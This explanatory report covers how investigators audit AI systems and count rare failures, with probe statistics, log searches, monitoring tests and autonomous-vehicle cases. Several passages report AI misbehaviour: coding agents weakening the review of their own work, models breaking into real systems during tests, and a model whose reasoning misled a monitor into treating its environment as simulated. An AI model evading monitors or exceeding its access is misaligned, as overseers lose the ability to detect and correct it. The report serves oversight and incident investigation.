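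Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in a larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on those with the most effective training against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

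AuditBench measures how well an agent can discover an unknown behaviour. After an incident, the investigator already knows one behaviour and needs to find its cause and extent. That task is closer to what the autoencoder did well in the auditing game. Internal tools may also add more when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the cause. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors without internal tools did much better on models that often stated their bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

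### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of the runs that contain a certain fault and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The fault occurs in 1 run in 10,000. Among a million runs:

- 100 contain the fault, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a rate that low, because it averages over all alarm thresholds.

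Counting the alarms doesn't help much either. A million runs without the fault would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100 by chance, and the fault adds only 94.

The probe can still save work. Reviewers who read only the flagged runs read about 1% of the million and see 95 of the 100 faulty ones. The probe also helps assess a run that is already under suspicion. An alarm multiplies the odds of the fault by 95, so if other evidence puts the chance at 50%, the alarm raises it to 99%.

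### Access

None of these methods works through an ordinary chat window or API, because a provider normally returns only the model's text.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | activations and labelled examples | the information is present |
| Sparse features | activations and an autoencoder for this model | a recognisable concept accompanies the failure |
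| Natural language autoencoder | activations and a trained pair of models | a hypothesis worth testing |
| Removal, patching or steering | the ability to change activations during a run | the representation influences the failure |

Anyone with enough computing power can do all of this with a model whose weights are public. After a first stage of training, a natural language autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half to train on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If a company has only lightly retrained a public model, an existing autoencoder may be reusable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied one to the difference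 between original models and retrained copies that hid a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases.

Only the developer can run these tests on a closed model, unless it gives others access. An outside investigator can still ask for a particular test, and should specify the hypothesis, controls and inputs before the developer sees any results.

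## Searching past records and monitoring continued use

A developer that won't let outsiders run tests inside its model can usually still search its own logs. If a defect causes one failure in 100,000 uses, the logs of a million past uses should contain about ten cases. If they contain none, the investigator can keep counting failures as people use the system. Both methods measure the system in real use, without simulated tools or invented scenarios.

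### Writing the failure class as a query

A record search starts from the narrow and wide failure classes that the investigator wrote down before opening the logs. For the false murder tip, the query could widen in four stages:

1. forms that the model submitted on police websites
2. forms that it submitted on any website
3. forms, emails and messages in which it stated a fact about a person
4. any output with a factual claim that has no basis in the model's input

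A filter on web addresses and actions can handle the first two stages. In practice, the last two need a language model to read everything and people to check what it flags.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a wide query of this kind. The research organisation Transluce wrote a rubric for "monitor evasion", in which a coding agent weakens the review of its work without permission. The rubric contained a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, and a language model applied it to real sessions. The model found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Someone who had searched only Transluce's logs would have thought the behaviour extremely rare. A search that finds few or no cases is therefore evidence only about the kind of use that the logs record.

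Some use may leave no searchable record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms stopped its safety filters from blocking anything or logging what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges with this setting on before April 2026. A search for flags from those exchanges would have found nothing, whatever people had typed.

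### How many cases the search misses

Recall is the share of true cases that a search finds. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) traces misses in one log-searching system to three causes. Some queries were too narrow. For example, a filter that kept only the ten most common addresses dropped an attacker's server that ranked eleventh. In other cases, the right log entry never reached the language model. Passing the model seven chunks of text instead of three raised recall on one incident from 50% to 100%. At other times, the model received the right entry but misread it.

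To measure recall, the investigator can plant known cases among the logs and count how many the search returns. The upper limit on the failure rate after a search that finds nothing is then

3 / (recall × number of logs)

With a million logs and perfect recall, this is 3 per million. With 60% recall it is 5 per million.

The 60% recall is itself an estimate. If it came from finding 12 of 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%, and the lower limit gives a bound of about 8 per million. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on document searches, calculates that finding 9 out of 9 known cases supports a recall of at least 70% with 95% confidence. When Anthropic widened its search for Claude's 2026 break-ins to 481 million transcripts, it found all four known incidents again. By the same calculation, that result supports a recall of only 47% or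 more.

Dividing by recall also assumes that the search finds real cases as easily as planted ones. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that the correction is exact only if recall is the same across the population. An investigator who has just studied the incident tends to write planted cases that resemble it, which probably makes recall look too high. It helps if someone who hasn't seen the query writes them instead.

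Reading a random sample of logs by hand avoids this problem but usually misses rare failures. If a failure occurs in 5 of every million logs, a sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of containing one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest addresses this with importance sampling that favours risky-looking content. The rates Pinterest measures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a further reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that no failures occurred.

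False matches matter too if there are too many for people to check. Dobi and colleagues correct for them with

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (recall − *f*)

where *f* is the share of harmless cases that the search wrongly flags. If 1 case in 1,000 is a true failure, recall is 90% and *f* is 1 in 1,000, the search will flag 1.9 per 1,000, almost twice the true rate.

A search with very low recall gives no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check's measured recall was therefore 0 out of 23, which makes the formula divide by zero.

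In 220 conversations, the written comments from the language model behind the check described 114 faults in the cart or the confirmation step. The model scored 113 of them under "brand voice", the loosest of its three categories. The final check ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a fixed rule. An investigator should therefore search the raw comments as well as the verdicts.

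### Exposure and waiting time

Monitoring needs a count of exposures as well as failures. For the false tip, an exposure is a visit to a page with a form, since the model can submit a tip only there. If 1 in 50 visited pages has a form, a million page visits include only 20,000 exposures. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that voluntary reports of drug side effects lack a count of exposures.

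How long the investigator has to wait depends on the failure rate and the weekly number of uses. The chance of seeing no failure in *t* weeks is

e^(−rate × uses per week × *t*)

Suppose people use a system 200,000 times a week. A defect that causes one failure in 100,000 uses will produce two failures a week on average, and the chance of two clean weeks is e^(−4), or 1.8%. The wait grows quickly for rarer defects:

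| Failure rate | Failures per week | Weeks for a 95% chance of a recurrence | The same, if monitoring catches 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 150 | 250 |

Monitoring can therefore settle the first case within a month, but the last case would take about three years even with perfect detection. No statistical test can shorten that wait much, because every test needs either observed failures or enough uses that failures would be expected.

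If a second failure occurs, the time since the first is evidence of how often the system fails. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes charts that track the gaps between failures and raise an alarm when one is improbably short. At 1 failure in 10 million uses, the average gap is 50 weeks, and a second failure would follow within two and a half weeks only about 5% of the time.

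### Three rules for raising an alarm

Anyone who checks the count every week needs a rule that accounts for repeated checks. With an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, a system without a systematic defect has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over ten evenly spaced checks.

**The sequential probability ratio test** compares two failure rates, an acceptable one (*r*₀) and a defective one (*r*₁). After *k* failures in *n* uses,

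likelihood ratio ≈ (*r*₁/*r*₀)ᵏ × e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*n*)

If the acceptable failure rate is 1 in a million and the defective rate is 1 in 100,000, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10, and each week of 200,000 uses divides it by about 6. The investigator declares a defect if the ratio reaches 19 and clears the system if it falls to 1/19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. Two weeks without a failure bring the ratio down to about 1/37, which clears the system. Three failures in the first week raise it to about 165, enough to declare a defect. With two failures that week, the ratio is about 16.5, so monitoring continues. The original incident isn't counted because it prompted the test.

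According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the US Vaccine Safety Datalink chose this test for its weekly checks. A pass, like any run without failures, provides almost no evidence that much rarer defects are absent.

**A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart** suits a system that may get worse later, for example after an update. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the rule that surgeons use:

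new score = max(0, old score + *w*)

Here *w* is log(*r*₁/*r*₀) after a failure and log((1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₀)) after a success. With the same two rates, a failure adds 2.3 to the score and a clean week subtracts 1.8, but the score never drops below zero. Without that floor, a long run of successes could push the score so low that a later rise in failures would go unnoticed.

A lower alarm level catches defects sooner but causes more false alarms. If the alarm sounds at a score of 4, two failures within a little over two days will trigger it. A system that starts failing at the defective rate will trigger it after about nine days on average, and one that stays at the acceptable rate will trigger it about once every 70 weeks.

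**Anytime-valid tests** let people check as often as they like and stop whenever they like. They use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 as long as the system is acceptable. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) multiplies them together and raises an alarm when

*e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₜ ≥ 1/*α*

If the system is acceptable, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the monitoring lasts. For a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20. Similarly, a gambler betting against the system at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The weekly factor in the ratio test above, 10ᵏ/6, is an e-value, so the investigator can use the same numbers and drop the lower limit. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the idea to CUSUM-style charts for detecting a later change. These charts control the average time between false alarms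 without requiring the observations to be independent.

These guarantees depend on a correct description of normal behaviour. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-detectors raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs on data from a deployed forecasting system, at every threshold tested. The deployed system used a different test of this kind, and the damage there came from the automatic response the test triggered. Before relying on such a test, a team should run it on data from a period they believe was sound and publish the number of alarms.

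### What breaks the count

A count that takes 150 weeks is of little use if the system changes every few months, because each new version may fail at a different rate and needs its own count. In a simulation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Pooling the results would underestimate the rate for Mythos 5 and overestimate it for the newer models.

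People may also start using the system differently. If a coding agent's users move from short tasks to long ones, failures per task may rise even though the model is the same. Cordier and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in surgery by giving each operation its own expected risk, based on the patient's age, illnesses and type of surgery. A team could likewise estimate each task's risk from its length and type, provided it has enough past failures to do so.

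Better record-keeping can make a system appear to be getting worse. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on two whooping cough vaccines, the older one seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted earlier trials. The team found that recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, most likely because data collection had improved.

Publicity has a similar effect. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The number of known break-ins by Claude then rose from none to three, although the runs were already over. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out new rules for disclosing such behaviour and was published with six reports. A monthly count of public incidents will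 jump at that point, regardless of how the models behaved. To compare the months before and after such an event, the investigator has to apply the same search to both.

Any count tends to be too low for the most recent weeks because reports arrive late. For example, the Philadelphia police learned in October about a tip from July. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that data from earlier checks won't change, so late reports and corrections can make their error rates unreliable.

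OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how the company paused access to a model after new kinds of failure, then changed its training, tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. That was surely safer than leaving the model running to count its failures. But a clean record after the repair can't show whether the original failures were one-offs, since a successful repair would produce the same record. If the failure was rare, a clean record doesn't prove that the repair worked either. At 1 failure in 10 million uses, the model would run for about a year on average before failing again, even if the repair did nothing. The team can keep a copy of the unrepaired version and run both versions on the same recorded inputs, away from real users.

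Faults can also return after a fix. In the coffee-ordering agent, several of the faults that reviewers found in a later batch were recurrences of earlier ones.

### How well current monitoring works

Few medical AI products have a plan for this kind of counting. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included one. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those had no continuous check for gradual change.

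Dolin and colleagues say the task is difficult because the correct diagnosis may arrive months later or never, and because an average can hide a failure in one group of patients. If a model's detection rate falls from 90% to 45% for a group that makes up 2% of cases, the overall rate drops by less than one percentage point. An investigator who starts from an incident has an advantage because the incident suggests which group to count separately.

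A clinical model's success can also make its predictions look wrong. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. When the drugs work, the predicted infection never happens, and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the log. Withholding predictions for randomly chosen patients would solve this but might put those patients at risk. By contrast, when software reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, its errors can go unnoticed because nobody looks at the images again. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection.

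Monitors for language model agents cover far more of the traffic, but their recall is uncertain. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents falls outside its monitoring, but IT Brief UK notes that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in real traffic. By October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a multi-layer system that the company tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

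Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on incidents it had already recorded. The monitors would have caught all of them except the one involving Claude Mythos 5. In that incident, the model's biased reasoning contributed to the failure and also misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. A monitor's recall on other kinds of failure may therefore be far higher than its recall on the kind under investigation, so investigators have to measure recall on cases that share the suspected mechanism.

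### From an alarm to a cause

When an alarm sounds, the first step is to check that the failures are real. At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled content. After an alarm, the model labels the same sample again, and human experts review the flagged cases that most affect the estimate. If the labelling was at fault, the team corrects the figures for the affected days.

A confirmed recurrence is strong evidence against a one-off, but it does not identify the cause. If a team counts three more false tips in a week, one flaw in the model could have produced all three, or a new test may have sent the model to many more pages with forms. Comparing failures per form instead of per week would help distinguish these explanations. Replaying the three cases would show whether they depend on the same factor.

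Medical researchers often look for a safety signal without following it up with a more rigorous study. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 studies that monitored vaccine safety with repeated checks and found this in two-thirds of them. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes its own monthly comparison with past rates as a rapid screening method with limited control for other explanations.

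Each new case makes the cause easier to find, because coincidental details of the first failure will probably be missing from the second.

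## Autonomous vehicle cases

Self-driving cars leave better records than most AI systems. The car stores what its sensors detected and what its software planned to do, the company knows which software version it was running, and serious crashes rarely go unreported. In 2025, people noticed that Waymo's driverless taxis were passing stopped school buses. Even with such records, the violations continued after the company found and removed one cause within two months.

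### One school bus in Atlanta

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On a two-lane road without a median, traffic in both directions then has to wait. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off with its lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued down the road past the extended stop sign. A phone video of the incident spread online.

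The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17, when it had a report of only this one incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency nevertheless called the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high". It based this on its discussions with Waymo and on the fleet's mileage, which had passed 100 million miles by July and was growing by about two million a week.

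Mileage supports that inference only if most violations go unreported. If every violation were reported, one in 100 million miles would mean a rate of at most about one per 18 million miles, and the long record would count in Waymo's favour. But a car that passes a bus leaves no wreckage and usually injures no one, so most violations may go unreported.

NHTSA also had a precedent from 2024, when it asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains. Waymo later gave the agency details of nine more, dated between February and December 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

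### Searching the bus cameras

Austin's school district could check the inference because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its video, which revealed cases that bus drivers had not reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By November 20, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists them.

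For the wide failure class, "passes a stopped school bus", this record search settled the question. Atlanta was not a one-off.

The number of known cases in each city depends heavily on who was looking for them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Koopman says Austin stands out because of its cameras, since reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing a violation as it happens. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since the previous May and Los Angeles had documented none. These counts are weak evidence of how the cars behave in either city.

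To turn the violations into a failure rate, an investigator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, vehicle by vehicle, in its December 2025 *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The only public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, who said the cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country. If the number is 3,000 and a tenth of them are in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be one failure in every 200 encounters. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of 2025, so the same violations come to about one per half a million miles, but an investigator can learn very little from that rate about what the next car will do when it meets a bus.

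Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* calculates that one in four Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles. But a taxi that drives all day encounters far more buses than a car parked at an office. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo does perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo's safety chief is confident that it does better. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how often each group encounters school buses.

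### What the August release changed

Waymo's engineers found a cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses. The software includes a feature that stops a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) adds that the feature existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour until then.

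This is a systematic defect with a known mechanism and known trigger conditions. The violations occurred only when the old feature and the new predictions were combined, so testing either one alone could easily have missed the defect. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations dated between September 25 and November 14. The company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

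The explanation also makes most of Waymo's 100 million miles irrelevant to this defect, because the cars drove them on older software. At most a few million miles can have been driven between the wide release and the Atlanta video. Koopman points out that if the behaviour was new, safe miles on earlier software had not predicted it.

However, the August release can't easily explain all the violations. Atlanta's count of nine starts in May, three months before the release. Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, about a month before most of the fleet had the new software. If any of those violations happened before the release reached the cars, something else caused them.

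Even the Atlanta video may show a different failure. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. The recall report dates its first known event to the same day, September 22. According to that report, though, Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the car slowed to 5 mph before continuing, so this may have been a different car.

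### Violations after the update

On November 5, Waymo told Austin's school district in a letter that it had updated its software to resolve the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, and the district concluded that the update did not work. Those five are weak evidence that it failed, though, because Waymo was still installing the update until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old version.

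The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in November. About three of the eight weeks in between were school holidays. At the earlier pace, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in the other five weeks, but even at that rate there was about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The failure therefore recurred after the update, but the count can't show whether the update made it less frequent.

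Waymo and the district had also tested the cars directly in early December. Waymo brought two cars to a school parking lot, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test. A test like this can vary the make of the bus and the angle of approach, but it leaves out most of the traffic and probably the confusion of a real street.

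On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then passed the bus, as did five human drivers.

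The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but here the car went ahead because a person had given it a wrong answer. Several different failures may therefore sit inside one count:

| What the car did | Known or possible cause | Would the November change fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waited, then drove on | It calculated that it was blocking the bus | Yes, if the change works as Waymo describes |
| Waited, asked, then drove on | The remote agent gave a wrong answer | No |
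| Drove around the bus from a side street (Atlanta) | Lights and sign out of view, according to Waymo | Unknown |
| Passed without stopping, as an Austin school official describes | Unknown | Unknown |

If an investigator replayed the January drive with the agent's answer included, the car would presumably pass the bus every time. Changing the recorded "No" to "Yes" would show whether the violation depended on that answer. Neither replay would show how often agents get this wrong. To find that out, someone would have to show many agents the same view from the car and count their answers. If one answer in 100 is wrong and the fleet asks the question 1,000 times a week, cars will receive about ten wrong answers a week, however good the driving software is. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about the use of remote operators across the industry.

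### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB added another violation, on March 25, 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Its preliminary report did not determine the probable cause. On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the recall had fixed the problem. It found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

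"A majority" does not prove that the update failed, because it compares unequal periods. The August release had been in wide use for only two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by then. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter before and after it, and the cause of each violation. Its December request covered much of this, including the software version, any contact with a remote agent and the paths the software had predicted for other road users.

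Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a period of about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. If its cars in Austin had still been receiving one citation a week, the chance of none in that time would be about 2 in a billion. Something has probably improved, provided that cameras and police were checking as before. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one citation every seven weeks. The clean period also doesn't show which change helped, since Waymo may have altered its software, its routes or the instructions to its agents.

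The public cannot check much of this, because NHTSA marks the incident totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The number of bus encounters and the number of earlier violations involving a remote agent are also missing. Footage from the bus cameras showed that the failure recurred, and Waymo's engineers found the first cause while analysing the rise in such events. The exchange with the remote agent revealed the second cause, which the video alone would not have shown.

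### A design gap in Tempe

Investigators sometimes need only one crash to tell a systematic defect from a one-off failure. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with a safety driver on board. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among its completed cases.

The car's logs showed that its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it held off braking for one more second, a delay Uber had added to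 prevent false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Anyone who read the design could see that the software would mishandle other people who crossed in the same way, and the log confirmed that it had done so here. A count of earlier failures could have added little to this evidence. The investigators could read the mechanism directly because Uber's software produced labels and predicted paths at each stage. A driving system that uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands may leave no such record.

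The logs and the design show why the failure would recur but not how often. If the safety driver brakes in time, the same failure becomes a routine takeover. To estimate the rate, an investigator would need to know how many pedestrians Uber's cars had met away from crosswalks and how often the safety driver had intervened. The investigation explained the crash but did not give this rate.

### Two cars and one towed truck

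In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

The second car's encounter with the towed pickup was a nearly ideal replay of the first car's. Both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup in the same traffic, and the comparison didn't rely on a simulator, which might have got the pickup's movement wrong. Waymo concluded that the software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup faced a different way from the truck towing it. The company updated its fleet and recalled 444 vehicles the following February.

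The first collision prompted the inquiry, so only the second counts as a trial. With one failure in one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in those conditions is 2.5% to 100%. That range is very wide, but a random error that occurs once in a million encounters falls far below it.

The second collision doesn't show how often such trucks appear, because both cars hit the same one, which may have been a rare case. Waymo's account of the mechanism is more informative, since it suggests that other vehicles towed at odd angles would cause the same mistake. Engineers could test how wide the trigger conditions are by varying the pickup's angle and direction in simulation. The public doesn't know how many towed vehicles Waymo's cars had passed safely, or whether a third Waymo car passed this pickup.

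### Cruise's estimate of recurrence

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it normally responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic.

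Cruise treated the collision as one that could recur, although many people would call it a freak accident because another driver first had to hit a pedestrian in exactly the wrong place. When the company recalled 950 cars in November, it estimated that without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Companies seldom publish a figure like this, and it is much more useful than a label. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. One event in that distance gives a 95% range from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles. Cruise's range is narrower, so it must be based on something besides the count, perhaps simulation or records of how often people end up under vehicles. The company did not publish enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

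Whether such a rate counts as rare depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have a similar collision every five weeks at the higher rate and about once a year at the lower one. The failure was systematic even though each car would almost never meet the conditions that trigger it.

Cruise's first report to federal regulators did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone who relied on that report would have classed the event as a collision with a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into the Cruise car's path, and it might well have looked unavoidable. The defect was in what the car did after it had stopped. Blad notes that California suspended Cruise's permits that month, after deciding that its cars could not safely operate without a human driver.

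### Tesla and the missing miles

In May 2016, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect in the legal sense.

The first of two choices that helped produce that result was the failure class. NHTSA examined whether the car's automatic emergency braking had performed worse than it should have, and found that braking systems of the time were not built for traffic crossing from the side, so by that standard nothing had failed. A wider class, "a driver trusts Autopilot and stops watching, and the car hits something it cannot handle", would have led the agency to look for different cases.

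NHTSA reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Quality Control Systems, a statistics consultancy, later obtained the data and found that many cars had no recorded mileage, the measure of exposure, for part of the period before the installation. Missing miles make the earlier crash rate look too high. If cars had 10 crashes in 10 million miles but the records contain only 5 million, the rate appears to be 2 per million instead of 1. Among the small minority of cars with complete records, the crash rate rose after the installation.

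The reversal means that the 40% figure was not evidence of safety. It does not prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous, because the cars with complete records may have differed from the rest. Even a correct figure could have hidden a defect that made one rare kind of crash more common, because it would have covered crashes of every kind.

In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a Florida road, and its driver was killed too. NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021 after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The following April, NHTSA opened a query into whether that remedy was adequate. The agency had identified the wider class of failure by counting cases over several years. Outsiders still can't work out how often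 the failure occurs, because they lack complete data on Autopilot mileage by type of road.

### A child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

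Waymo responded that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its simulation a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This kind of test replaces the software in the recorded scene with a reference driver, a model of how a careful person reacts. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the software starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner.

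That may well be right. If even an attentive person would have hit her harder, the software's reactions were not at fault. The comparison is also evidence about relative safety in this one scene. But it does not change the probability that a Waymo car will hit another child outside a school. A system can react faster than any human and still have the same kind of collision every month if it regularly drives past schools too fast to stop in time.

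The comparison also seems to assume that the human driver would have been going 17 mph, since it puts that driver in "this same situation". But slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph, so a car going 15 mph, with the same braking from the same point, would have stopped before reaching the place where the child was hit. Even the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model could have stopped in time from 9 mph. A simulation that starts when the child appears doesn't assess whether the software slowed down beforehand.

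NHTSA's question is closer to whether the failure would recur. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children around. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places. If the software treats the street outside this school like any other 25 mph street, it will do the same at other schools.

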